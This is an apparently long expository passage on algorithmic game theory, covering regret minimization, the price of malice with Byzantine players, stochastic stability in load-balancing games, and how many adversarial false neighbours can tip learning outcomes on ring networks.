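In some games, low regret protects the group as well as the agent that has it. The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2008) replaces equilibrium with the weaker assumption that agents have low regret. Its price of total anarchy is the best possible welfare divided by the lowest average welfare such agents could reach. This is never lower than the price of anarchy, because agents at an equilibrium have zero regret.

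In one example, k souvenir sellers choose each day where in a city to set up their stands, and each of n tourists buys from the first stand they come across. A fair share is n/k customers, and a seller with low regret gets at least about n/(2k−2), whatever the others do. With ten sellers and 900 tourists, a fair share is 90 customers and the guaranteed minimum is about 50.

This is because a seller can always copy a competitor. Without this seller, the other k−1 would average n/(k−1) customers each. By setting up next to one of them at random, the seller would get at least half of that on average. Blum and colleagues extend the argument to show that some fixed location must do at least this well across all the days. A seller with low regret does nearly as well as that location. The other sellers may be Byzantine, since the argument doesn't depend on how they choose their locations.

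Their other result with Byzantine players concerns valid games, such as internet providers choosing which cities to serve, where welfare is the number of people with access. In these games, extra participants add less and less to welfare, each player earns at least what its presence adds, and the players' combined earnings do not exceed total welfare. If welfare also never falls when someone joins, players with low regret secure on average at least half of the best welfare they could achieve without the Byzantine players, however many of those there are.

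To see why, suppose average welfare were less than half of that optimum. Adding the honest players' optimal choices to everyone's current choices would then raise welfare by more than half the optimum. Because of diminishing returns, this increase is at most the sum of what each honest player would earn by switching alone to its optimal choice. But the honest players currently earn less than half the optimum in total, so at least one of them would gain by switching, which contradicts its low regret.

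These guarantees depend heavily on the type of game. In a valid game of this kind, a Byzantine player can waste its own contribution but cannot destroy what others create. Blum and colleagues point out that in some other games, adding Byzantine players can make both total welfare and the payoffs of low-regret players arbitrarily bad. Other guarantees assume limits on what the adversary can do. *Beyond Equilibria* (2009) proves a welfare bound for repeated auctions with Byzantine bidders who never bid more than their true values.

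### The price of malice

The price of total anarchy compares a group's outcome with the best possible one, so it does not separate the harm done by adversaries from the harm done by ordinary selfishness. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) introduced the price of malice to separate the two. It is the cost of the worst equilibrium with a given number of Byzantine players, divided by the cost of the worst equilibrium without them. For the ring, the corresponding ratio of total payoffs is 20/16.6, or about 1.2, when the adversary has two false neighbours with fixed victims.

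Their main example is a grid of computers. Each computer's owner can pay 1 for anti-virus software or risk losing L if the computer is infected. A virus starts at a random computer and spreads through all connected computers that lack protection. Byzantine owners say they have installed the software but have not.

In one example, 10,000 computers form a square grid with L = 100, and every second column is protected. An unprotected column has 100 computers, so each of them has a 1% chance of infection and an expected loss of 1. This equals the price of the software, so nobody gains by changing, and the total cost is 10,000. If ten of the supposedly protected computers are Byzantine, one in each of ten successive protected columns, they join eleven unprotected columns into one block of 1,110 computers. The chance of infection in that block rises to 11%. These ten computers, 0.1% of the grid,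 more than double the total cost, raising it to about 21,100 for the honest owners.

This assumes that the owners are unaware of the Byzantine computers. Moscibroda and colleagues also consider owners who know how many there are and prepare for the worst possible arrangement. More of these owners may install the software, which also protects their neighbours. Selfish owners normally ignore that benefit, so fear could bring the group closer to what is best for it. Moscibroda and colleagues prove that fear cannot reduce the cost of the worst equilibrium by a factor of more than 48/√π, or about 27, but this bound does not establish that the cost falls at all.

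*Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008) proves that malice can also help in another setting. Players share resources that slow down with use, and each player has some probability of being malicious. In some of these games, the worst equilibrium involves less delay when players may be malicious than when all of them are certain to be selfish. The result compares only worst equilibria, so the group's usual outcome may not improve.

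The structure of a network can also limit the harm. *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan, 2009) studies traffic divided among parallel links whose delay rises linearly with load. A planner directs the honest traffic and an adversary directs the rest. An adversary that controls a tenth of the traffic raises the delay per unit of honest traffic by at most 5% over the optimum without malice, and does no more harm than selfish drivers would. But if the network also has a route through every link, the adversary can do harm proportional to the number of links by sending all its traffic along that route.

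### Why low regret does not choose a convention

In coordination games, an agent can have zero regret while the group is at the worse convention. All-y is an equilibrium on the ring, so when every agent always plays y, each has zero external and swap regret. The same is true at all-x, so a regret bound is consistent with both 77% efficiency (all-y) and 100% efficiency (all-x).

Regret does not measure the difference because it compares an agent's options while holding the others' choices fixed. If the agent had played x for long enough, its neighbours might have followed, and all of them would then have earned more.

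Agents can have low regret even if the group never settles down. If all ten agents alternate together between x and y, each earns 2.3 per round on average. An agent that always played x while its neighbours kept alternating would earn only 1.3, so every agent's regret is negative. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) makes the related criticism that averages over time can hide instability, and reports that play can be chaotic even when swap regret is as low as possible.

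The convention that agents reach under a low-regret algorithm can depend on where they start. For example, suppose two agents both use Hedge with a learning rate of 0.01 and observe the expected payoff of each option in every round. Each agent does better by choosing x if the other plays x more than 43% of the time, and y otherwise. The agents gradually converge on x if both start by playing it 45% of the time, but on y if both start at 40%.

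An adversary can exploit this with very little deviation. Suppose both agents start at 45%, but one plays only y for the first 20 rounds and then follows the algorithm. The early rounds push the honest agent below the threshold, and the two converge on y. The adversary's cumulative deviation is 18. Over 10,000 rounds, the honest agent earns about 2,900 less than it would have without the deviation, a loss of 23%. Yet its regret is lower, at about 60 compared with about 80 if nobody had deviated.

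## How far apart are the worst equilibrium and the outcome that noise selects?

Chung and colleagues proposed a variant of the price of anarchy called the price of stochastic anarchy. The price of anarchy divides the cost of the worst equilibrium by the lowest possible cost, and the variant uses the worst stochastically stable outcome in place of the worst equilibrium. On the ring of ten, with total payoffs in place of costs, the price of anarchy is 1.3 and the price of stochastic anarchy is 1. In other games the two ratios differ much more, even without an adversary, and sometimes the outcome that noise selects is worse than the worst equilibrium.

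### Two jobs on two machines

Much of the work on this gap concerns load-balancing games. Each agent has a computing job and picks a machine to run it on. All the jobs on a machine finish together, after a time equal to the sum of their running times, and each agent wants its job to finish as early as possible. The outcome is worse for the group when the makespan, the time until the last machine finishes, is longer.

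In an example by Chung and colleagues, job 1 takes 1 hour on machine A and 1/δ hours on machine B, while job 2 takes 1/δ hours on A and 1 hour on B. With δ = 0.01, each job takes 100 hours on its slower machine.

| Job 1 | Job 2 | Both jobs finish after | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 hour | Yes |
| B | A | 100 hours | Yes |
| A | A | 101 hours | No |
| B | B | 101 hours | No |

When both jobs are on their slow machines, an agent that switches alone shares a machine with a 100-hour job and finishes an hour later than before. The price of anarchy is therefore 100, or 1/δ in general, and grows without limit as δ approaches zero.

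Only that one hour keeps the bad equilibrium in place. If agents use log-linear learning and each hour of delay lowers their payoff by 1, then at β = 2 an agent in the bad equilibrium switches by mistake in 12% of its revisions. The other agent can then cut its time from 101 hours to 1 by switching too. Leaving the good equilibrium takes a mistake that adds 100 hours, so noise selects the good equilibrium, and the price of stochastic anarchy here is 1.

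*Smoothed Analysis of the Price of Anarchy* (Roth, 2007) compares the price of stochastic anarchy with smoothed analysis, a method for judging algorithms. Some algorithms are very slow on a few contrived inputs but fast on almost all inputs near them. Smoothed analysis starts from the worst input, changes it slightly at random and measures the running time after the change, so an input that is slow only in its exact form no longer counts. The price of stochastic anarchy does something similar for equilibria, but it disturbs the agents' choices, not the game. Chung and colleagues limit the comparison to games whose stochastically stable outcomes are all equilibria.

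### Agents that imitate their own past success

Chung and colleagues obtained their results for imitation dynamics, a learning rule they adapted from Jens Josephson and Alexander Matros. Before each round, an agent randomly samples σ of the z rounds it remembers. Unless it makes a mistake, it then repeats the action it took in the sampled round where it got its highest payoff. The agent needs to know only its own past actions and payoffs.

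Without mistakes, imitators repeat any joint choice that fills their memories, even one that is not an equilibrium, because they have nothing else to imitate. Noise determines which of these joint choices last. If both jobs are on their slow machines, a single mistake has no lasting effect, since both agents finish later in that round. But if both agents err in the same round, each finishes in 1 hour. That round is the best in both memories, and if both agents keep drawing it, they repeat its choices until those fill their memories. Two mistakes are therefore enough to leave the bad equilibrium, but leaving the good one takes at least σ mistakes, because any agent that draws a good round will repeat its choice.

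By the same reasoning, noise selects one of two equilibria whenever it is better for both agents. If neither is better for both, the worse equilibrium can survive, but Chung and colleagues prove that its makespan is at most twice the optimum. Suppose the optimal makespan is 1 hour. In the worse equilibrium, one agent (the loser) takes more than an hour to finish, so the other must finish no later than it did at the optimum, and therefore within an hour. The loser could move to the other agent's machine, where its own job would also take at most an hour, and finish within two hours. Since it prefers to stay where it is, it must already finish within two hours.

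The bound of 2 is nearly tight. Suppose job 1 takes 1 hour on A and 0.99 on B, and job 2 takes 1.98 hours on A and 1 on B. The optimum puts job 1 on A and job 2 on B, with a makespan of 1. The reverse arrangement is also an equilibrium, with a makespan of 1.98, and it is stochastically stable under imitation. If both agents err at once from the optimum, job 1 finishes 0.01 hours sooner, so its owner keeps choosing B and eventually drives job 2 onto A. Under log-linear learning, however, leaving the optimum has a resistance of 0.99 and leaving the reverse arrangement has a resistance of only 0.01, so noise selects the optimum. The price of stochastic anarchy therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the game.

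### Bounds for more jobs and machines

Chung and colleagues prove that the price of stochastic anarchy under imitation is still finite with n jobs and m machines. Their proof compares the ways play can enter and leave a very costly equilibrium.

1. If the makespan is more than m times the optimum, at most n simultaneous mistakes lead to an outcome within m times the optimum. The agents on the overloaded machines, and on the machines that they would use at the optimum, all jump to their optimal machines at once. Each finishes sooner than before and keeps to its new choice.
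2. In the other direction, with fewer than σ mistakes, an agent settles on a new machine only if its job takes no longer there than the agent currently waits. Running times on newly used machines can therefore rise only gradually, each being at most the sum of n earlier ones.
3. There are only nm running times in the game, so this growth has to stop. Anything costlier than the resulting limit is harder to reach than to leave, and noise does not select it.

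The upper bound is m times the (nm+1)th term of a generalised Fibonacci sequence, which starts with n ones and in which each later term is the sum of the previous n. For two jobs and two machines, the bound is 10, although the true value is 2. For four jobs and four machines, it is about 37,000.

The highest known cost of a stochastically stable outcome is far lower. Chung and colleagues construct games with m machines in which such an outcome costs m times the optimum. With four machines, job 1 saves a little time by taking job 2's machine and drives job 2 onto the first machine, where it takes twice as long. Job 2 then saves a little time by taking job 3's machine, and so on, until the last job takes four times as long as at the optimum. A slightly more complicated game costs m+1 times the optimum, or 5 times with four machines.

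Chung and colleagues conjectured that the true value grows only in proportion to m. The worst equilibrium that no coalition of agents would want to leave is exactly m times as bad as the optimum, so if the conjecture is true, uncoordinated mistakes protect a group about as well as the ability to form coalitions. *Evolutionary Solutions and Internet Applications for Algorithmic Game Theory* (Chung, 2009) still lists it as a conjecture, and nobody appears to have settled it since.

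### Identical machines

The gap is smaller when all machines are equally fast. With m machines, the makespan of the worst equilibrium is then at most 2(1 − 1/(m+1)) times the optimum, which is 4/3 for two machines and approaches 2 as m grows. The ratio reaches 4/3, for example, when two machines run four jobs of 2, 2, 1 and 1 hours. If the long jobs share one machine and the short jobs share the other, the makespan is 4 hours. A long job that moved would still finish after 4 hours, so this is an equilibrium. The optimum puts one long and one short job on each machine and takes 3 hours.

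If agents revise one at a time by log-linear learning, and each weights its waiting time by the length of its job, noise selects the allocation with the lowest sum of squared loads. The sum is 4² + 2² = 20 at the bad equilibrium and 3² + 3² = 18 at the optimum. An equilibrium only requires that moving any single job would not lower the sum, while an allocation with the lowest sum also requires that exchanging groups of jobs between machines would not lower it.

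*Tighter Bounds on the Inefficiency Ratio of Stable Equilibria in Load Balancing Games* (Mamageishvili and Penna, 2015) proves that, for any number of machines, the fullest machine in the selected allocation takes at most 4/3 as long as the fullest machine in the optimal one. Asadpour and Saberi had earlier proved a bound of 3/2. The new proof sets the optimal time to 1 hour and derives a contradiction from assuming that the fullest machine in the selected allocation takes more than 4/3 hours.

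1. Every job on the fullest machine is longer than a. Otherwise, moving a shorter one to the emptiest machine would lower the sum of squares.
2. Because no exchange of jobs lowers the sum either, every other machine must hold two jobs longer than a, or one job so long that no job longer than a fits beside it within an hour.
3. At the optimum, no three jobs longer than a third of an hour can share a machine. The long jobs from the other m−1 machines therefore take up the room of m−1 machines.
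4. The fullest machine holds either three jobs longer than a, or one very long job and another longer than a. Either set needs more room than the one remaining machine has.

Mamageishvili and Penna give a family of games in which noise can select an allocation with a makespan nearly 7/6 of the optimum. The smallest version with whole numbers and four machines has jobs of 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 7 hours. The optimal loads are 7, 9, 9 and 9. Another allocation has loads of 10, 8, 8 and 8, and both have a sum of squared loads of 292, the lowest possible. In the long run, every assignment of jobs to machines that produces either set of loads is equally likely, but 144 assignments produce the loads with a makespan of 10 and only 48 produce the optimal loads. At high precision, the group therefore spends three-quarters of its time at the worse makespan.

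### When noise does not help

In some games, such as the stag hunt, noise selects the worst equilibrium. *Airdrop Games* (2025) studies how a blockchain project can reward its contributors with tokens. In one example with two agents, the project has value only if both contribute, so there is one equilibrium in which both contribute and another in which neither does. Log-linear learning selects joint contribution only if each agent's reward is more than twice its cost of contributing. If the reward is one and a half times the cost, joint contribution is still an equilibrium, but noise selects the one in which neither agent contributes and the project is worthless.

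Other games have only one equilibrium, so noise cannot select a better one. *Stochastic Stability in Internet Router Congestion Games* (Chung and Pyrga, 2009) studies senders who share an internet router that drops excess packets at random. Suppose 100 senders share a capacity of 5,000 packets, and each dropped packet costs a sender as much as a delivered one earns. At the only equilibrium, every sender sends 99 packets, of which 50 arrive and 49 are lost. Each sender's payoff is 1, compared with 50 if everyone sent 50 packets. Imitation dynamics select this equilibrium, with an efficiency of 2%. The paper also examines a router that drops the excess packets from whoever sends the most. Under that rule, noise selects the efficient outcome of 50 packets each.

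### When agents revise at the same time

Refinements of equilibrium, such as perfect and proper equilibria, also discount implausible equilibria by adding further conditions. As *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) points out, the outcomes that meet these conditions are still equilibria, so the worst of them cannot be worse than the worst equilibrium overall. The same bound holds for an average over equilibria. In an example from *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, agents reach an equilibrium with cost 1 from 74% of starting points and one with cost 2 from the rest, for an average of 1.26. A stochastically stable outcome need not be an equilibrium, so the bound may not hold for selection by noise.

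The gap can depend on when agents revise their choices. Suppose each agent decides independently at each step whether to revise, so that any set of agents may move at once, and each compares its options as if the others will stay where they are. With eleven 1-hour jobs on three identical machines, every equilibrium has loads of 4, 4 and 3, which is optimal, so the price of anarchy is 1. Yet the agents can move from an equilibrium to any other allocation without any of them making a mistake.

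1. An agent on a machine with four jobs would also finish after 4 hours on the machine with three, so it is indifferent. All four agents on one such machine may therefore move at once, which changes the loads to 0, 4 and 7.
2. Every agent now expects to finish after 1 hour on the empty machine. If all of them move there together, the loads become 11, 0 and 0.
3. The other two machines are now empty and equally attractive. Any set of agents may leave, and each may go to either machine, so any allocation can follow.

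Agents that happen to revise one at a time can also return to an equilibrium from any allocation by choosing their best options. All allocations therefore form a single recurrent class, and every one is stochastically stable. The worst allocation puts all eleven jobs on one machine, and its makespan is 2.75 times the optimum. With more jobs, this ratio approaches the number of machines, m. It can never exceed m, because the makespan is at most the total work and the optimum is at least 1/m of the total work.

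| Identical machines | Worst equilibrium | Selected by noise, one agent at a time | Selected by noise, any set of agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | at most 1.33 | up to 2 |
| 4 | 1.60 | at most 1.33 | up to 4 |
| 10 | 1.82 | at most 1.33 | up to 10 |
| 100 | 1.98 | at most 1.33 | up to 100 |

The values in the last column depend on ties. With twelve jobs instead of eleven, the equilibrium loads are 4, 4 and 4, any agent that moves loses an hour, and noise selects only these optimal allocations. The column gives the worst stochastically stable outcome, which may be rare.

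A larger group gives a better idea of the typical harm. Suppose there are 1,001 one-hour jobs on two machines, precision is high, and each agent revises with probability p at every step. The agents who revise on the fuller machine all move to the other one, which then becomes the fuller. The loads end up alternating, with the fuller machine holding about 1/(2−p) of the jobs. If p is 0.1, that is 527 jobs, 5% above the optimum of 501. If p is 0.5, it is 667 jobs, 33% above. If everyone revises at every step, all 1,001 jobs move back and forth together. Even a group that starts at an equilibrium soon falls into this pattern.

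*From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that when agents revise independently, noise can fail to select the outcome with the highest potential. One remedy is to go back to having agents revise one at a time, as in binary log-linear learning, where the revising agent compares its current option with a single alternative drawn at random. The paper cites a proof by Marden and Shamma that this rule does select the outcome with the highest potential.

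Simultaneous revision does not cause this harm in games where agents gain from making the same choice. Suppose ten agents need a connection and can share the cost of either of two cables, one costing 1 and the other 10. If all use the expensive cable, each pays 1, and an agent that switched alone would also pay 1, so this is an equilibrium that costs ten times the optimum. With n agents and an expensive cable that costs n, the price of anarchy is n. But agents can move from the expensive cable to the cheap one without making a mistake, either one at a time or together, whereas the first to leave the cheap cable would pay 10 instead of 0.1. Noise therefore selects the cheap cable under either timing, so the selected outcome has the optimal cost. Noise also selects all-x on the ring under either timing, because leaving all-y has a resistance of at most 2 and leaving all-x has a resistance of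 at least 2.6.

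## How many adversarial agents does it take to change the selected outcome?

When every agent on the ring follows log-linear learning, the selected outcome is all-x for any positive payoff gain α. Brown and colleagues worked out how many false neighbours playing y an adversary needs to change the selected outcome to all-y. Each of the adversary's k false neighbours adds 1 to a different victim's payoff from y. Because a larger α makes x more attractive, the results are thresholds on α.

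The susceptibility of a network to a given kind of adversary is the payoff gain below which that adversary can make all-y the selected outcome. The network's resilience is the payoff gain above which all-x is the selected outcome whatever the adversary does. Despite the name, a lower resilience value means a more robust network. Susceptibility never exceeds resilience. If the payoff gain is between the two, the adversary may be able to prevent all-x from being selected without making all-y the selected outcome.

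On a ring of n agents, susceptibility depends on k and on whether the adversary picks its victims once (fixed), at random anew at each step (random), or in response to the current state (reactive).

| False neighbours (k) | Fixed | Random | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/n | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 to n−1 | k/n | 1/2 | (n−1)/n |
| n | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the ring of ten with α = 0.3, a fixed adversary therefore needs four false neighbours, while a random or reactive adversary needs only one.

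### Fixed victims

If the set of victims never changes, the game still has a potential function, and each victim that plays y adds 1 to the potential. All-x has potential n(1+α) and all-y has potential n + k, so all-y has the higher potential when α is below k/n.

On the ring of ten with α = 0.3, all-x has potential 13. Two false neighbours raise the potential of all-y only to 12, so all-x is still selected. Three raise it to 13, and at high precision the group then spends equal time in all-x and all-y. Four raise it to 14, and all-y is selected.

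All-y must also have a higher potential than every mixed state. Brown and colleagues prove that it does if the adversary spreads its victims as evenly as possible around the ring. With four victims on the ring of ten, the spacing doesn't matter. The mixed state with the highest potential, 13.5, has four adjacent victims on y and everyone else on x.

The same comparison applies to any network. All-x gains α on every link and all-y gains 1 for every false neighbour, so a fixed adversary can convert everybody only if it has more than α false neighbours per link.

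### Random victims

When the adversary picks victims at random, the game has no potential function, so Brown and colleagues calculate resistances instead. Any agent may or may not be a victim when it revises its choice. As mistakes become rarer, the probability of a move depends only on whichever case makes it easier. Victims switch to y more easily, and other agents switch to x more easily. The false neighbours therefore lower the resistance of moves towards y without raising the resistance of moves back to x.

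On the ring, the two routes compare as follows.

1. To leave all-x, one victim switches to y. It gives up 2(1+α) from its real neighbours and gets 1 from the false one, so the resistance is 1+2α.
2. An x agent next to the new y agent gets 1+α from x. If it becomes a victim, it gets 2 from y, so it switches without giving anything up as long as α is below 1. The rest of the ring can follow in the same way.
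3. To leave all-y, one agent that is not a victim switches to x and gives up 2. Its neighbours then gain by following whenever they are not victims.

Noise selects all-y if 1 + 2α < 2, that is, if α < 1/2. With α = 0.3, the resistances are 1.6 and 2.

The number of victims does not affect this comparison. Having five random victims instead of one makes the easier case five times as frequent but does not change how quickly its probability shrinks as precision rises. The threshold changes only when every agent is always a victim, because no agent can then leave all-y at a cost of 2. Brown and colleagues prove that in every network, not just the ring, susceptibility is the same for any number of random victims from 1 to n−1.

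This result is easy to misread, because at realistic precision the number of victims matters a great deal. Suppose there is one random victim among ten agents and precision is high. An x agent at the edge of a stretch of y agents switches only if it is the victim, which happens in a tenth of its revisions. A y agent at the edge switches back unless it is the victim, so it does so in nine-tenths of its revisions. The stretch is thus nine times as likely to shrink as to grow. Multiplying such ratios along the whole path gives the approximate odds of all-y over all-x:

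[k/(n−k)]^(n−1) · exp((1−2α)β).

With k = 1 and α = 0.3, the first factor is about 1 in 390 million. The second factor, exp(0.4β), offsets it only once β reaches about 49. At that precision, a victim leaves all-x less than once in 10^34 revisions. On a ring of 100 with ten random victims, all-y becomes the more likely outcome only when β exceeds about 540.

Brown and colleagues checked their thresholds numerically on a ring of three, where the first factor is only 1/4. They set α to 0.375, between the fixed threshold of 1/3 and the random threshold of 1/2, and gave the adversary one false neighbour. As β rose, the random adversary converted a growing share of the agents and the fixed adversary converted a shrinking share, as the theory predicts.

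### Victims chosen in response to the group

A reactive adversary can always place a false neighbour where it has the most effect. With only one to place, its best policy is to attack an x agent next to a y agent. The resistances are then the same as for a random adversary, so the threshold is again 1/2.

With more false neighbours, the adversary can also make it harder for agents to switch from y to x. Suppose an agent playing y has one real neighbour playing x, one real neighbour playing y, and a false neighbour playing y. It gets 2 from y and 1+α from x, so switching to x has a resistance of 1−α. Without the false neighbour, the resistance would be zero.

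With two false neighbours, the adversary can guard both sides of the first agent that switches to x. This raises the resistance of leaving all-y from 2 to 3−α, which exceeds the resistance of leaving all-x, 1+2α, when α is below 2/3. With three, it can guard both ends of the longest stretch of x agents and use the third to attack. If x spreads from a single agent, the resistance of leaving all-y is 2 + (n−2)(1−α), or 7.6 on the ring of ten with α = 0.3. If x starts in two places, the resistance is at least 4. Both are well above the 1.6 needed to leave all-x.

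Adding more than three false neighbours does not raise the threshold further until every agent has one. Until then, some agent without a false neighbour can leave all-y with a resistance of 2, and false neighbours cannot raise the resistance of any later step in the spread above 1−α.

The next table covers the ring of ten with α = 0.3. It compares the selected outcome with whichever of all-x and all-y is more likely at a precision of 5. The odds for random and reactive adversaries are approximate.

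| Adversary | Selected by noise | Likelier at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | All-x | All-x, 3.3 million to 1 |
| Two fixed victims | All-x | All-x, 148 to 1 |
| Four fixed victims | All-y | All-y, 148 to 1 |
| One random victim | All-y | All-x, about 4,700 to 1 |
| One reactive victim | All-y | All-x, about 19 to 1 |
| Three reactive victims | All-y | All-y, more than 1,000 to 1 |

A single moving false neighbour is thus enough in the limit, but not at this precision. The result for three reactive false neighbours holds without such extreme precision, because the guards stop the stretch of y agents from shrinking.

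### Harm without converting the whole group

An adversary that cannot make noise select all-y may still do lasting harm. In a ring of 100 agents with α = 0.3 and ten fixed victims, the susceptibility is 10/100, or 0.1, so noise does not select all-y. But if the ten victims are adjacent, noise does not select all-x either.

Brown and colleagues give a condition for this on any network. Consider a set of agents that play y while everyone else plays x. This state has a higher potential than all-x if α is below

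(victims in the set − links from the set to outside) / (links with at least one end in the set).

For the ten adjacent agents, this is (10 − 2)/11 = 8/11, or about 0.73. At α = 0.3, the state in which these ten play y has potential 134.7, compared with 130 for all-x and 110 for all-y. It is therefore the stochastically stable state, and at high precision the ten agents play y almost all the time.

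The group's efficiency is still 96%, but the ten victims together earn 18 from their real neighbours instead of 26, a loss of 31%. A designer who checked only whether the adversary could bring about all-y would miss this loss.

Susceptibility and resilience differ widely in this example. Ten fixed false neighbours can convert the ring of 100 only if α is below 0.1, but they can dislodge all-x whenever α is below 0.73. On the ring of ten, the two thresholds are equal.

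For k adjacent victims, the condition becomes α < (k−2)/(k+1). With α = 0.3, four adjacent victims are enough to keep their small stretch of the ring at y, however large the ring is. A fixed adversary would need more than 300,000 victims to convert an entire ring of a million agents to y.

### How much efficiency an adversary can destroy

An adversary can do more harm by splitting agents between x and y than by moving them all to y, because links between agents on different options yield nothing. Paarporn and colleagues measure the harm by the efficiency of the worst stochastically stable outcome, counting only links between real agents. In their model, a false neighbour that plays x adds 1+α to the payoff its victim expects from x.

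The adversaries differ in two respects. An informed adversary knows who is linked to whom and can target particular agents, while an uninformed one cannot. A static adversary keeps the same victims, while a dynamic one can change them at random or in response to the current state. The table gives the lowest efficiency each type can cause on a very large ring with α = 0.5.

| Share of agents that are victims | Static, uninformed | Dynamic, uninformed | Static, informed | Dynamic, informed |
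|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 67% | 93% | 62% |
| 30% | 100% | 67% | 80% | 52% |
| 50% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 52% |
| 75% | 83% | 67% | 60% or less | 52% |
| 100% | 67% | 67% | 52% | 52% |

The static, uninformed adversary looks harmless up to 50% partly because it chooses only how many false neighbours to use, and the calculation assumes they are placed where they do the least damage. If they are spread thinly and their share is below α, no stretch of agents has enough of them to stay on y.

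The dynamic, uninformed adversary can bring about all-y with any positive share of victims. This lowers efficiency to 1/(1+α), or 67% for α = 0.5 and 77% for α = 0.3, and extra false neighbours cannot lower it further. The result holds for any α below 1, whereas Brown and colleagues' random adversary fails once α exceeds 1/2. Unlike theirs, this adversary keeps some victims permanently and moves only the remaining false neighbours at random.

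The permanent victims make all-y harder to leave. When x spreads around the ring, each permanent victim except the last adds 1−α to the resistance. With T permanent victims, all-y is selected if α is below T/(T+1), so nine of them and one roaming false neighbour are enough for any α below 0.9. On a large enough ring, even a tiny share of the agents provides as many permanent victims as the adversary needs, and the victims' locations do not matter. The warning about precision applies here too, because y spreads only when a roaming false neighbour happens to land at the edge of a y stretch.

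A static, informed adversary with a small budget does the most harm by concentrating its victims, as in the example of ten adjacent agents. To keep a long stretch of the ring on y, it needs about α false neighbours per agent. If α = 0.5 and 10% of the agents are victims, it can keep a fifth of the ring on y. Each y link there yields a third less than an x link, so efficiency falls by about 7%. When the share of victims reaches α, the adversary can keep the entire ring on y and does as much harm as the dynamic, uninformed one.

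Once the share of victims reaches α, which is half the agents for α = 0.5 and 30% for α = 0.3, the static adversary can use any further victims to break up the ring. From then on, its knowledge of the network helps more than the ability to move would. Paarporn and colleagues conclude that an adversary with few false neighbours gains more from being able to move them, while one with many gains more from knowing the network.

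The worst pattern for α = 0.5 alternates five y agents with two x agents. Of every seven links, four join two y agents, one joins two x agents, and two join an x agent to a y agent and yield nothing. Counting each link's payoff once, the seven links yield 5.5, compared with 10.5 if all seven joined x agents, so efficiency is 52%. For α = 0.3, the worst pattern alternates four y agents with two x agents, and efficiency is 55%.

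An adversary that can move its false neighbours needs far fewer of them to maintain this pattern. A static adversary needs six for every seven agents, or 86%. A dynamic, informed one needs only two, or 29%, plus one extra for the whole ring to repair any damage. A y agent in the middle of a stretch would lose 2 by switching, so the adversary needs to protect only the two ends, and it can move its false neighbours when the ends move. The difference is greater for long stretches. With α = 0.3, a stretch of 100 y agents takes 33 static false neighbours but still only two moving ones.

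Paarporn and colleagues also simulated rings of 10 to 30 agents at a precision of 25. Groups that started from random choices and faced a dynamic, uninformed adversary averaged 77% efficiency on the ring of 30 with α = 0.3, in line with the theory. The runs with the other three types of adversary started at the predicted outcome, so they are evidence that it persists, but not that a group starting at all-x would reach it in the time simulated.

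### Why denser rings resist better

A false neighbour always adds one link to its victim, so it has less influence on a victim with more real neighbours. Paarporn and colleagues study this effect by linking each agent on a ring to its d nearest neighbours on each side, where d = 1 gives the ordinary ring.

A ring of n agents then has dn links. The potential is (1+α)dn when every agent plays x, and dn plus the number of false neighbours when every agent plays y. To convert everybody to y, a static adversary must attach false neighbours to more than a fraction dα of the agents, which is impossible once dα reaches 1.

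A dynamic, uninformed adversary faces a similar threshold. Consider an agent playing x at the edge of a long stretch of agents playing y, with d neighbours playing each option. If it also has a false neighbour, its payoff is d+1 from y and d(1+α) from x, so it gains by switching to y only if α is below 1/d. Otherwise y cannot spread freely, and this adversary does no damage, whatever its budget.

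Density also makes it harder for the adversary to hold part of the ring. A stretch of y agents has d(d+1) links to the outside, which yield nothing, so the adversary has to make up for more lost payoff at the edges. The table gives the requirements for α = 0.3.

| Real neighbours per agent | Share of static victims needed to convert everyone | Smallest stretch static victims can hold on y | Can a dynamic, uninformed adversary convert a large ring? |
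|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Over 30% | 4 agents | Yes |
| 4 | Over 60% | 18 agents | Yes |
| 6 | Over 90% | 138 agents | Yes |
| 8 or more | Impossible | None | No |

These figures assume that each agent has at most one false neighbour. *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions* lets the adversary attach several to the same agent, gives every agent a small personal penalty p for choosing y, and assumes that all agents in a connected group end up on the same option. To convert a connected group of n agents with m links, the adversary then needs mα + np false neighbours, rounded up.

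The protection in that model comes from the number of links, and packing the same links more tightly does not increase it. With α = 0.3 and p = 0.1, a fully linked group of ten agents has 45 links, and the adversary needs 15 false neighbours to convert it. If the same 45 links form a line of 46 agents, the adversary needs 19, because y is personally worse for each agent and the line has more agents. The dense ring is more secure than the sparse one only because each agent has more links.

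More links can also help when there is no adversary. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, studied log-linear learning at a fixed precision on networks where every agent has the same number of neighbours. They proved that the long-run probability of perfect coordination rises with that number. An agent with more neighbours loses more by deviating when they all choose the same action, so it makes fewer mistakes.

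Denser networks are not always more robust. *The Effect of Network Topology on the Equilibria of Influence-Opinion Games* (2025) simulates a different model, in which two sides compete to influence opinions on a social network. Very local networks and complete networks both resisted the adversary, while moderately connected ones were vulnerable. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) runs simulations with policies extracted from language models. Denser networks usually took more committed agents to overturn, but not for every language model.

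### Other networks and other adversaries

Most of the exact thresholds apply only to rings, where every agent is in the same position. Brown and colleagues' condition for fixed victims covers any network, but checking it directly requires examining every set of agents. With 100 agents there are about 10^30 sets, and letting the adversary choose its victims multiplies the work.

Averages can also mislead when part of a network is sparse. Suppose ten agents are all linked to one another, and a chain of ten more is attached to one of them. The network has 55 links, so with α = 0.3 a fixed adversary needs 17 false neighbours to convert all twenty agents. But it needs only five to keep the whole chain on y, if it attaches one to every other agent in the chain, starting with the agent next to the dense group.

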